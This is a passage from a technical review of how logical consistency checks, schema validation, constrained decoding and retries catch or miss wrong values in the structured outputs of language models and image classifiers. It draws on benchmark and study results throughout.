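Under an "exactly one of two" rule, reversing every answer never creates a contradiction, so the rule can't be used to tell correct answers from reversed ones. A mutual exclusion rule can be used for this if some item belongs to neither category. With three or more exclusive categories it always can, because at least two of the true answers are "no", and reversing them gives two "yes" answers, which the rule forbids. A subsumption rule works if the larger category has a member outside the smaller one.

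This reasoning uses rules that compare true answers with each other. The two rules of Platanios and colleagues do less to rule out the reversed solution. Their conclusion is that a classifier is making an error, which is nearly true in the reversed solution because the error rates there are near 1. The paper's assumption that classifiers beat chance therefore probably still matters, even with these rules.

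### Which scores are possible

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel works out which scores are possible given the observed answers, rather than estimating the most likely error rates. This approach is more cautious and requires no assumption about independence.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, gives an example with ten items, each of which is truly A or B. A possible evaluation of a classifier consists of the number of true A's, the number it got right, and the number of B's it got right. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 such combinations. Suppose the classifier answered A four times and B six times. It can't have more than four A's or six B's right, which leaves 210 combinations. The counts must also add up, since every A answer is either a correctly labeled A or a mislabeled B. Writing $R_A$ for the number of A answers,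 $R_{A,A}$ and $R_{B,B}$ for the correct answers of each kind, and $Q_B$ for the number of true B's,

$$R_A = R_{A,A} + (Q_B - R_{B,B})$$

This leaves 35 combinations, because zero to four of the A answers and zero to six of the B answers may be right, and 5 × 7 = 35. The classifier could still score anything from 0 to 10.

A second classifier can narrow the range of possible error rates only if it disagrees with the first. On every yes-or-no item where the two differ, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. If they agree on every item, their error rates are equal but could be anything from 0 to 100%, because their shared answers could all be right or all be wrong.

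Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms. The user sets a standard, such as getting more than half of the true A's and more than half of the true B's right. For each possible number of true A's and B's, the alarm checks whether all the classifiers could meet the standard. This check is an integer linear program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. If no possible counts of true A's and B's allow every classifier to pass, at least one of them fails the standard.

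For example, suppose one classifier answers A eight times and B twice on ten items, while another answers A twice and B eight times. The first gives only two B answers, so it can get more than half of the B's right only if there are at most three. Likewise, the second can get more than half of the A's right only if there are at most three. Together these limits allow at most six items, but there are ten, so the alarm goes off. If the classifiers had instead split their answers seven to three and three to seven, the alarm would not go off, because with five A's and five B's in the answer key, both could get more than half of each label right.

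Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried the alarm on three language models that graded a fourth model's 281 arithmetic answers. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53. GPT-4 Turbo marked 47 as correct, so it could have recognized more than half of the correct answers only if there were at most 93. Those limits add up to 146 answers, but there were 281, so at least one of the two models must have missed half or more of the answers in its category. The labels show that both did, as Mistral caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers and GPT-4 Turbo recognized 21 of the 44 correct ones.

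The published counts contradict a later example in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025). Two graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The paper concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on all three labels, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* puts the limit at 46%. But if the answer key is exactly what one grader wrote, with 4 firsts, 18 seconds and 3 ties, that grader scores 100%. The other matches 3 of the 4 firsts, 10 of the 18 seconds and all 3 ties, so both graders exceed 50% on every label and the alarm should not have gone off. This looks like a mistake in the calculation rather than in the logic. Anyone building such an alarm can test it the same way, by using each grader's answers as the key for the other.

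### When the disagreeing parties are fields of one output

Platanios and colleagues had up to six opinions on every category. A model that fills in a record gives one value per field, so there are no other votes to show which of two contradictory fields is wrong. The fields can still check each other. Suppose a model records whether a photograph is indoors and whether it is outdoors, and exactly one must be true. The second field then works like another classifier for the first question. If the fields have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and are both wrong in a share $e_{12}$ of the records, the share of contradictory records is

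$$c = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}$$

When two fields are wrong in the same record, their errors produce no contradiction. Suppose 2% of the records are contradictory and the two fields are equally accurate. If their errors were independent, each field would have an error rate of about 1%. But the contradiction rate would also be 2% if each field were wrong in 10% of the records and both were wrong in 9%. Assuming independence would then underestimate each field's error rate by a factor of ten.

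Errors within a record often have a common cause. A language model writes the fields in order, using earlier values as context for later ones, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes an early mistake as corrupting that context. If the model mistakes a kitchen for a patio, it will probably get both fields wrong. A model can also misplace a whole record. When models rearranged known records into a hierarchy in *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), they put some students from Class 1 under Class 2. Among the misplaced values that the researchers could trace in synthetic tasks, 98.6% had moved together with every other field of their record, so rules that connect only those fields would still hold.

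*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how much error contradictions can miss. It tests 15 open-weight models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must have accepted a false claim. When two models both do this, they share an error, and the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often both accept a false claim. The paper proves that the answers alone cannot give a higher bound.

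For the models' own answers, the bound covered 71–98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the models answered yes too often, which leads them to accept both claims. After the researchers corrected for that, the bound covered 30–78%. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on both claims of each pair. On three of the four datasets, the bound covered only 5–39% of the probes' shared errors. When these probes were wrong, they often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which produces no contradiction. Training for consistent answers can therefore make errors harder to detect without removing them. Dawid and Skene's method was not a safe substitute. The researchers had intended its estimate of the shared error as an upper limit, but on film reviews it was usually below the true rate.

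A developer could have different models fill in different fields, but different models' errors aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one dataset. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. Some items may be hard for every model, but that violates the independence assumption just as a shared flaw would. Choosing models from different families had little effect in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

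*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without any assumption about dependence, the share of items whose true answer is yes could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever a group of models answers, because the models might answer the same way whether the truth is yes or no. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a model says yes to 30% of the items, and tests on labeled data show that it answers correctly on at least 90% of true yeses and at least 90% of true noes, the true share is between 22% and 33%.

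The share of records that hard rules flag is a lower bound on the share that are wrong. To estimate the share that are wrong, someone has to label a random sample of the unflagged records. In the photograph example with shared errors, 2% of the records are contradictory and another 9% have both fields wrong. In a sample of 500 unflagged records, a reviewer would find about 46 wrong records, or 9.2%. Adding the flagged records gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.092, or about 11%, which is the true share of wrong records.

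## Benchmarks of outputs that pass schema validation but hold wrong values

When a benchmark has an answer key, researchers can count the wrong records that a check misses instead of estimating error rates. Several benchmarks from 2026 allow this for schema validation. In most of them, almost all of the stronger models' records pass validation, but a large share of those records contain wrong values.

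### How many valid records are wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a JSON schema, and asking for a record that answered the question. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 documents converted from PDF, and 115 meeting transcripts. A value counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, and a record that failed schema validation scored zero on every value.

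These are some of the results on the Wikipedia passages. Records with complex schemas count for more in the averages.

| Model | Records that pass validation | Values right | Records entirely right | Flag recall of schema validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% | under 1% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% | 3% |
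| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% | 23% |

The last column, recall, is the percentage of records that failed validation divided by the percentage that were at least partly wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, that is 14.2 ÷ 62.4, or 23%. An invalid record can't match the answer key, so validation flags have 100% precision. Recall is poor for every model and worst for GPT-5.4, which follows schemas best.

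Singh and colleagues write that models with above 97% schema compliance still got 17% to 31% of values wrong. In their results, the range for those models is 17% to 25%. The 31% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B, whose schema compliance is well below 97%.

Some of these "wrong" values are probably fine. A model that writes "United States" where the answer key has "American" scores zero, and so does one that lists the right items in a different order. One of the published schemas has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, which almost no model would word exactly as the key does. Giving credit for shared words raises GPT-5.4's score from 82.5% to 88.7%. The answer key also has errors in roughly 3% of the Wikipedia records the researchers sampled.

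Other mismatches are clearly errors. In one meeting, the participants gave their target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", which is a valid string and a plausible market. Meetings were by far the hardest source. Qwen3-30B's output passed validation for 99.1% of meetings, but only 19.7% of its values for them were correct.

The researchers turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so the figures may understate what the models can do. The benchmark's later rankings, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, add newer models and combine the three sources. Claude Opus 4.7 passes validation on 99.3% of records and gets 78.7% of values right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passes on 96.6% and gets 82.0% right. Newer models have since replaced both, and none of the benchmarks in this section measures the accuracy of output values for a model released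 in autumn 2026.

A smaller test on business documents found a similar gap. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, extracted fields from 100 invented invoices and complaints through six software set-ups, three times each. Of the 1,194 records that passed validation, 642 (54%) scored below the maximum. The researchers treat these as candidates for review because no person had checked them yet.

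### Which wrong orders a rule could catch

These totals don't show whether cross-field rules would do better than a schema. A study of restaurant orders comes closer to showing this, because its records contain fields that constrain one another.

Li (2026) wrote 300 customer requests for a menu of seven products in *When JSON Is Not Enough*. A model had to turn each request into a record with a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety), a list of items, and any allergies or dietary constraints. Four open-weight models processed every request twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. An order counted as correct only if the status, items and constraints all matched the answer key exactly. Li called an order unsafe if the model accepted something the restaurant should not make, such as a dish containing the customer's allergen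 or an item that isn't on the menu.

| Model | Schema | Passes validation | Right | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | in prompt | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | in prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | in prompt | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
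| Gemma-2-2B | in prompt | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

With the schema enforced, validation flags nothing for any of the four models. Its result is the same for GPT-OSS 120B as for Gemma-2-2B, a small, old model that got 98% of orders wrong.

Rules that draw on the menu could catch some of these errors. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and Qwen accepted the order. If the record lists dairy as a constraint and cheese sauce as an addition, an accepted status contradicts them. If the model did not record the constraint, the record is consistent and the rule misses the error. Qwen also accepted a burger with pineapple, which a list of permitted additions for each item would catch. Another customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen ordered both with avocado, which is a valid order but doesn't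 match the request.

Li did not count how many wrong orders a rule could catch from the record alone, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. With the schema enforced, 62.5% of all orders were wrong and 16.1% were unsafe, so rules that caught every unsafe order and nothing else would find about a quarter of the wrong ones.

Such rules would catch none of GPT-OSS 120B's errors, since it accepted no unsafe orders and still got 18.7% wrong. It did worst on requests that conflict with the customer's diet, accepting none of them but getting only 37% of the records fully right. The answer key requires an order that isn't accepted to have an empty item list, and checking that cross-field rule might have caught some of the other 63%. The rest may have differed from the key only in how they recorded the diet. Under Li's scoring, leaving out a default size also makes an order wrong.

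### What happens when the decoder enforces the schema

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of correct orders in Li's test, but it made answers considerably less accurate in other tests. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 synthetic problems each, including two-step arithmetic, tracking who holds an object, and true-or-false logic. The models answered each problem in five output formats, producing 15,000 outputs in total. The two relevant formats here are one where the prompt simply asks for JSON and one where constrained decoding forces the answer into a schema.

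| Outcome | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Passes validation | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Most of the 39-point rise in the last row comes from outputs that would otherwise have been invalid, and the rest comes from the drop in accuracy. The two Qwen2.5 models lost accuracy, but SmolLM2 gained some because it was so bad at writing JSON unaided. Ray separately tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

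In a second task, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, but 91.5% of the entries were right when the prompt asked for JSON, compared with 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same schema. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

The calendar schema has fields for a start time and a duration but not an end time, so a rule can't check whether the times add up. Adding an end time would help only if the model took it from the request. If the model calculated the end time from its own wrong duration, the fields would still agree.

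One of Ray's error types, a reasoning trace that disagrees with the answer field, is a contradiction in this report's sense. Ray publishes no count of these errors, so we can't tell from the study how often comparing the trace with the answer would have revealed a wrong answer.

The damage extends beyond the smallest models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, using 200 school mathematics problems and five repetitions. Asking made little difference. Then enforcing a JSON grammar lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.5% to 55.2%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 95.1% to 93.9%. All of these models are small by current standards, and neither study establishes what happens with a frontier model.

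By contrast, Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that enforcing the schema raised most models' content scores, though much of the gain probably comes from the scoring. Across 14 tasks, four of the five models improved, and Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 0.771 to as much as 0.986. On a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) instead of numbers, and their content score rose from 0 to 1 when the decoder forced a number. Chavan's scoring therefore appears to give an invalid output no credit for its content, whereas Ray's answer score does give credit.

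The two results are consistent if enforcement both recovers right answers written in the wrong format and sometimes changes the answer. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model gets the format wrong without enforcement. Chavan also found a case where even the content score was too high. Llama-3.2-1B wrote an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and got full marks because the score checked only that a body was present.

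One way to reduce wrong answers is to let the model solve the problem first and put the answer into the schema afterwards. In a smaller test by Ray with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. All of the outputs were valid, so a validator would have flagged none of the 59.3% that were still wrong.

### Whether an invalid output is more likely to be wrong

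In Ray's results for all tasks together, when the prompt asked for JSON without enforcement, validation failures were almost no help in identifying wrong answers. The answer was right in 19.5% of the valid outputs and 20.0% of the invalid ones. Outputs that were both valid and right made up 12.0% of all outputs, and those with the right answer in an invalid format made up another 7.7%.

The average hides large differences between tasks:

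| Task | Right among valid outputs | Right among invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 10% | 43% |
| True-or-false logic | 82% | 14% |

On the logic problems, 82% of the valid outputs had the right answer. Once the decoder made every output valid, 33% were right, and validation could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. On arithmetic, keeping only the valid outputs would have discarded most of the right answers. Some of the difference may come from pooling three models of unequal skill, but a team still can't assume that the outputs that fail validation are the ones with wrong answers.

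In a tool call, a model names a function for a program to run and supplies its arguments. Luv Verma tested three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, with 40 items per category in each of five repetitions. The scoring compared the function and arguments with the expected ones.

| Model | Valid calls, schema not enforced | Valid calls, enforced | Right calls, not enforced | Right calls, enforced |
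|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, so schema enforcement had no formatting errors to correct, and almost half of their calls remained wrong. For Qwen, enforcement made another 15.5% of calls valid and another 5.5% right. If enforcement left the other calls unchanged, about a third of the malformed calls had the right content, compared with 62% of the well-formed ones, so a malformed call was a weak sign of wrong content.

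The schema also can't stop a model from calling a function when it shouldn't. On requests where no available function applied, Qwen3-8B made no call 91.5% of the time and Mistral-7B only 46.0%.

Output that fails to parse can still contain the right answer. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 responses to one task contained JSON that the benchmark could read. A looser search found a verdict in all 872, and 70% of these were right. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 returned readable JSON 98.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 100% of the time. These are the newest models in any of the studies here, but parse rates alone don't show how often their values were right.

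The software around the model can also cause failures. In the test by Shapiro and colleagues, three of the six set-ups passed validation on only about a third of the extraction runs, although all six used the same model. Each document was run three times, so a rate this close to one in three suggests a technical problem in two of the runs. The valid records from the plainest of these three set-ups scored 0.92 on average, the same as those from the set-ups that never failed.

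### Cross-field checks and retries

Only one of these studies, Amit Verma's study of nine models, reports how often models broke explicit cross-field rules. It included four such rules. Of the 3,997 attempts, 2,875 reached the cross-field stage, and none of those broke a rule. Another 263 attempts failed mainly because a text was too long (590 counting the cases hidden under formatting errors), and 126 failed mainly because an identifier had the wrong pattern.

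The prompt described all four rules. It didn't mention a pattern check on individual identifiers that ran at the same stage, and outputs failed this check four times. Three of those failures came from GPT-4o mini on the same question. Four failures are very little data, but they fit the suspicion that models followed the cross-field rules partly because the prompt described them.

When an output failed, Verma sent it back with the error message, up to three times. These retries produced a valid output for 679 of the 704 first attempts that failed. More than two thirds of the 704 came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrapped all its first attempts in code fences.

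Haiku also accounts for 24 of the 25 cases that retries never fixed. In each, a text was over the length limit from the first attempt to the last. The first error message didn't mention the length, because the code marks hid that fault from the parser. Overall, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages left out a schema violation that was already there. Verma suggests removing the code marks before writing the message, but did not test this. Verma also did not compare these retries with ones that omitted the error message, so some of the success may come from just trying again.

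Retries helped much less in a small trial of 25 tasks by Shapiro and colleagues. Three set-ups failed validation on 20% to 40% of tasks, and retrying did not raise the pass rate of any of them. The software was probably at fault, since the same model passed every time in the other three set-ups. The researchers also added task-specific checks, which are closer to cross-field checking. Average scores rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on questions about company policy and from 0.920 to 0.933 on handling support requests, but did not change on database queries. Each figure is based on 15 test items.

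Neither study shows that retrying makes the values in a record more accurate, and Verma did not score content. This hardly matters when a text is too long, because the error message identifies the fault and the model can shorten the text. But when fields contradict each other, the model can satisfy the rule by changing a number it had read correctly, as the smallest repair sometimes does. The original error then remains, and the flag that would have prompted a person to check the invoice is gone. A developer who retries after a contradiction should therefore keep the first record and its flag, and have the model reread the document instead of just correcting its JSON.

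## Experiments on image classifiers that assign many attributes

Image classifiers that assign many attributes to one picture give contradictory answers far more often than the language models in Amit Verma's study. Researchers have counted these contradictions on hundreds of thousands of images. Such a classifier gives each attribute a score between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, so its output for one image is a record of yes-or-no fields. Ordinary training evaluates each attribute separately, so it does not directly make the fields agree.

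### Impossible and incomplete predictions

*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) introduces FH37K, a dataset of 37,565 face photographs with 22 attributes for beards, mustaches, sideburns and baldness. Some attributes exclude each other, some imply others, and some form groups in which exactly one must be true. For instance, a mustache that connects to a beard requires a beard, and each face must have one of four labels for beard area: clean-shaven, chin only, side to side, or information not visible.

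The "exactly one" rule is workable because "information not visible" is one of the options, so a chin hidden behind a scarf still has a correct answer. The rule has to allow two answers for partly hidden beards, because annotators marked both the visible part and "information not visible" for these.

A prediction is impossible if it contains two mutually exclusive attributes or breaks an implication. It is incomplete if it contains no attribute from a group that requires one.

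The baseline, a standard image network pretrained on a general image collection, got 90.22% of the attribute values right on the labeled test images. When the researchers counted contradictory predictions as wrong, its accuracy fell to 53.29%. The stricter score appears to discard all 22 values of a contradictory record, including the correct ones, so the drop doesn't mean that nearly half of the values were wrong. The relative drop in accuracy was 41%, the same as the share of images in a separate unlabeled set for which the network made contradictory predictions.

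That set contained 603,910 faces. Four classifiers trained by ordinary methods gave inconsistent predictions for 52.35% of them on average.

| Training | Incomplete | Impossible | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary | 331,870 | 1,038 | 55.1% |
| From scratch, with consistency penalty | 470,806 | 117 | 78.0% |
| Pretrained, ordinary | 240,761 | 6,001 | 40.9% |
| Pretrained, with consistency penalty | 307,576 | 300 | 51.0% |
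| Pretrained, balancing yes and no | 31,512 | 313,044 | 57.1% |
| Pretrained, ordinary, gaps filled in | 0 | 11,134 | 1.8% |

### Why answering no is a cheap way to be consistent

The consistency penalty cut the impossible predictions of the classifier trained from scratch by almost 90%, but it added about 139,000 incomplete ones. The penalty has two parts. Let $P_{ex}$ be the rate at which a yes for one attribute comes with a yes for something it excludes, and $P_d$ the rate at which a yes comes with the other attributes it requires. With the weights that Wu and colleagues chose, the penalty is

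$$\left(P_{ex} + 24\,(1-P_d)\right)^2$$

A classifier can avoid both kinds of violation by predicting "no" for the attributes involved. Two exclusive attributes don't conflict when both are "no", and an implication holds whenever its "if" part is false. Only the "exactly one" rule forbids a group in which every attribute is "no", and the penalty doesn't include that rule.

Ordinary training already biases the classifier toward answering no, because most attributes are absent from most faces. Without the penalty, the classifier trained from scratch correctly identified 93.72% of absent attributes but only 54.97% of present ones. Adding the penalty lowered the figure for present attributes to 46.13%. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, did not reflect this drop and barely changed, from 88.82% to 88.90%.

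The classifier that balanced yes and no was trained with extra weight on whichever answer was rarer for each attribute. It found 81.75% of the true yeses, the most of any classifier in the study, but it also made more than 300,000 impossible predictions. A team that counted only impossible predictions would have ranked it last and ranked the classifier that missed more than half of the true yeses first.

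### Filling in the missing answers

Wu and colleagues also had a program pick the highest-scoring option in any group where no option reaches the threshold. For example, if "clean-shaven" scores 0.3 and the other beard areas score less, the program labels the face clean-shaven.

This removes every incomplete prediction by construction, but it can create impossible ones, because the new answer may contradict the answer in another group, such as "clean-shaven" with a beard length of "short". For the pretrained baseline, impossible predictions rose from 6,001 to 11,134, while the total share of inconsistent predictions fell from 40.9% to 1.8%.

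When contradictions were counted as wrong, accuracy rose from 53.29% to 88.83%. Most of this gain comes from the scoring, because 90.22% of the individual values were already right before the program filled anything in. Roughly one value in ten was wrong both before and after. The program recovered some missing answers, raising the share of true yeses that the classifier got right from 63.73% to at least 68.78%. But it removed nearly all of the flags and only a few of the errors. As with retries, a team should save the flags before running the program.

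Combining the penalty with filling, during both training and testing, gave the lowest rate of inconsistent predictions, 0.93%. This combination had an accuracy of 89.89% when contradictions were counted as wrong. A new annotator independently labeled 1,000 of the images and agreed with the original labels 94.05% of the time, so some of the remaining "errors" may be disagreements about the labels.

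### Contradictions in human labels

Human labels contradict each other too. In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) checked CelebA, a widely used collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 attributes each. They found 1,503 images labeled both "bald" and "receding hairline", 235 labeled both "mustache" and "no beard", and 139 labeled as having a beard and not being male.

Whether these are errors depends on what the labels mean. In everyday English, a man can have a mustache and no beard, but CelebA treats a mustache as a type of beard. Some women have beards, so the rule behind the 139 cases has exceptions. The researchers describe violations of their strongest rules as "impossible in most cases".

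The three conflicts affect at most 1,877 images, or less than 1% of the collection. Cleaning the labels changed at least one label on 63,557 images (31.8%). Flag recall can't be calculated from these numbers, because the three conflicts are only examples and some changes came from new definitions. Still, contradictions seem to have exposed only a small part of the label errors.

LogicNet is a method for training a consistent classifier even on labels like these. A second network learns to distinguish consistent sets of labels from inconsistent ones. Its training examples include human labels that a program has made inconsistent, for instance by adding a second beard area or deleting the only one listed. This network's outputs guide the classifier's training.

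Answering no for every attribute would score 76.87% on the original CelebA labels, so the researchers instead averaged the accuracy on true yeses with the accuracy on true noes. On FH37K, counting contradictions as wrong lowered this average from 79.23% to 48.50% for the ordinary baseline and from 83.65% to 71.55% for LogicNet. However, the ordinary baseline reached 80.14% with its gaps filled in. LogicNet's advantage is that nobody has to design a filling step for each group of attributes.

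CelebA has no groups that require exactly one yes, so most missing answers there break no rule. Counting contradictions as wrong lowered the classifiers' scores by about 4 points on average, far less than on FH37K. The drop was smallest, about 1 point, for a classifier that found only 56% of the true yeses, and largest, about 12 points, for one that found 86%. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the rules restrict combinations of yeses. Without "exactly one" rules, a classifier can therefore appear more consistent than others because it misses more of the true yeses.

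### Road scenes

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for 22 driving videos. The videos have boxes around road users and traffic lights, and each box can have any of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules (214) forbid a pair of labels on the same box, such as a red and a green traffic light. All but two of the others limit who can do what; for example, only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross. The last two require every box to contain a road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light to have a location.

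The labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 satisfy all the rules. The researchers trained six video models without the rules and tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 89% of the predictions broke a rule at every threshold. The original paper gives a slightly higher minimum of just over 90%.

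Many of these violations probably come from missing labels. The share of contradictory predictions rose to 99% at a threshold of 0.9, where the models assign fewer labels. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require something to be present. The study doesn't count incomplete and impossible predictions separately, so this can't be confirmed. Some predictions were impossible, since all six models sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green. One model correctly labeled a light red, then labeled it both red and green one frame later.

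The researchers kept only rules that every human label satisfied. This protects correct records from being flagged, but it also means a true rule can be lost because of labeling mistakes. For example, they dropped the rule that nothing can move toward and away from the camera car at the same time, because some incorrect labels violated it.

More accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules. The same was true in a medical example from *Machine Learning with Requirements*, where classifiers predicted a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, yet the neural networks predicted at least one fall for over 99% of patients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did so for about 20% of patients, although they were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

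### Repairing the road labels

Giunchiglia and colleagues also repaired the contradictory predictions in two ways. The first follows the same principle as Fellegi and Holt's method and changes as few labels as possible. The second gives each label a weight based on how accurately the model predicts it, so the repair tends to change the less reliable labels.

Both methods made every prediction consistent. Before the repair, the models' six detection scores ranged from 27.6 to 30.8 out of 100 on the looser of two standards for where a box must be. Changing the fewest labels lowered all six scores, by 0.16 to 0.40 points. Using the reliability weights left one score the same and raised the others by up to 0.16 points. This supports weighting fields by reliability, though the effect is tiny for a repair that altered around nine in ten predictions. The detection score may understate the effect,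 because it depends on how a model ranks its answers, and the repair moved each changed label's score only just across the threshold.

These studies of faces and road scenes count contradictions, but they don't report how often a particular field in a contradictory record was wrong, or what share of the wrong records contained a contradiction. Without those figures, readers can't use a violation rate of 40% or 90% to calculate the recall of a contradiction check or to locate errors.

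### Flag recall from taxonomies

Studies of taxonomies often publish enough to calculate flag recall. A classifier might name a bird's order, family and species, and a program can check whether that path exists in the taxonomy. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, report both the share of impossible paths, which needs no labels, and the share of images with every level right, which does. An impossible path always contains an error, so

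$$\text{flag recall} = \frac{\text{share of impossible paths}}{1 - \text{share with every level right}}$$

Li, Gangireddy and colleagues (2025) report both numbers for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, in *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They compared ordinary training on each dataset with training that also rewards agreement between levels.

| Dataset | Training | Impossible path | Some level wrong | Flag recall |
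|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | None on this dataset | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Birds | Ordinary | 21.9% | 49.8% | 44% |
| Birds | With consistency | 5.9% | 27.1% | 22% |
| Aircraft | Ordinary | 17.9% | 61.7% | 29% |
| Aircraft | With consistency | 8.5% | 38.5% | 22% |
| Butterflies | Ordinary | 10.1% | 27.9% | 36% |
| Butterflies | With consistency | 3.2% | 22.5% | 14% |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 11.8% | 63.5% | 19% |
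| Chest X-rays | With consistency | 19.3% | 53.8% | 36% |

The check catches almost every error the untrained bird classifier makes, but that classifier is nearly always wrong. After ordinary training, the check catches between a fifth and just under half of the wrong records, depending on the dataset.

Consistency training made the bird classifier more accurate and its remaining errors harder to find. The share of images with an impossible path fell by 16 points, while the share with a coherent error fell by only about 7 points, from 27.9% to 21.2%. Recall also fell for aircraft and butterflies. The exception was X-rays, where contradictions became more common even as the total number of errors fell.

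Some contradictions arise because the levels depend on different parts of the picture. In an example from Park and colleagues, one part of a classifier responded to a bicycle and predicted "motor vehicle", while another responded to what a person was wearing and correctly predicted "feather boa". The two labels do contradict each other, but a person can resolve the contradiction by looking at the image.

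### Vision-language models and taxonomies

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text, and their answers to related questions also conflict. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) asked LLaVA and InternVL to name an object, the scene it came from and a broader category such as indoors. LLaVA's scene fitted the object it named in 62% of trials, and InternVL's did in 84%. Rules about which objects belong in which scenes have exceptions, since a bed can stand in a garden.

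A biological taxonomy gives hard rules. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, asked about a million four-choice questions, each about one level of a taxonomy for one image. Their main measure is hierarchical consistent accuracy, the share of images for which the model gets every level right:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_{ij} = \text{truth}_{ij}\right]$$

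Here $N$ is the number of images and $L_i$ is the number of levels for image $i$. The bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one wrong level makes the whole product 0.

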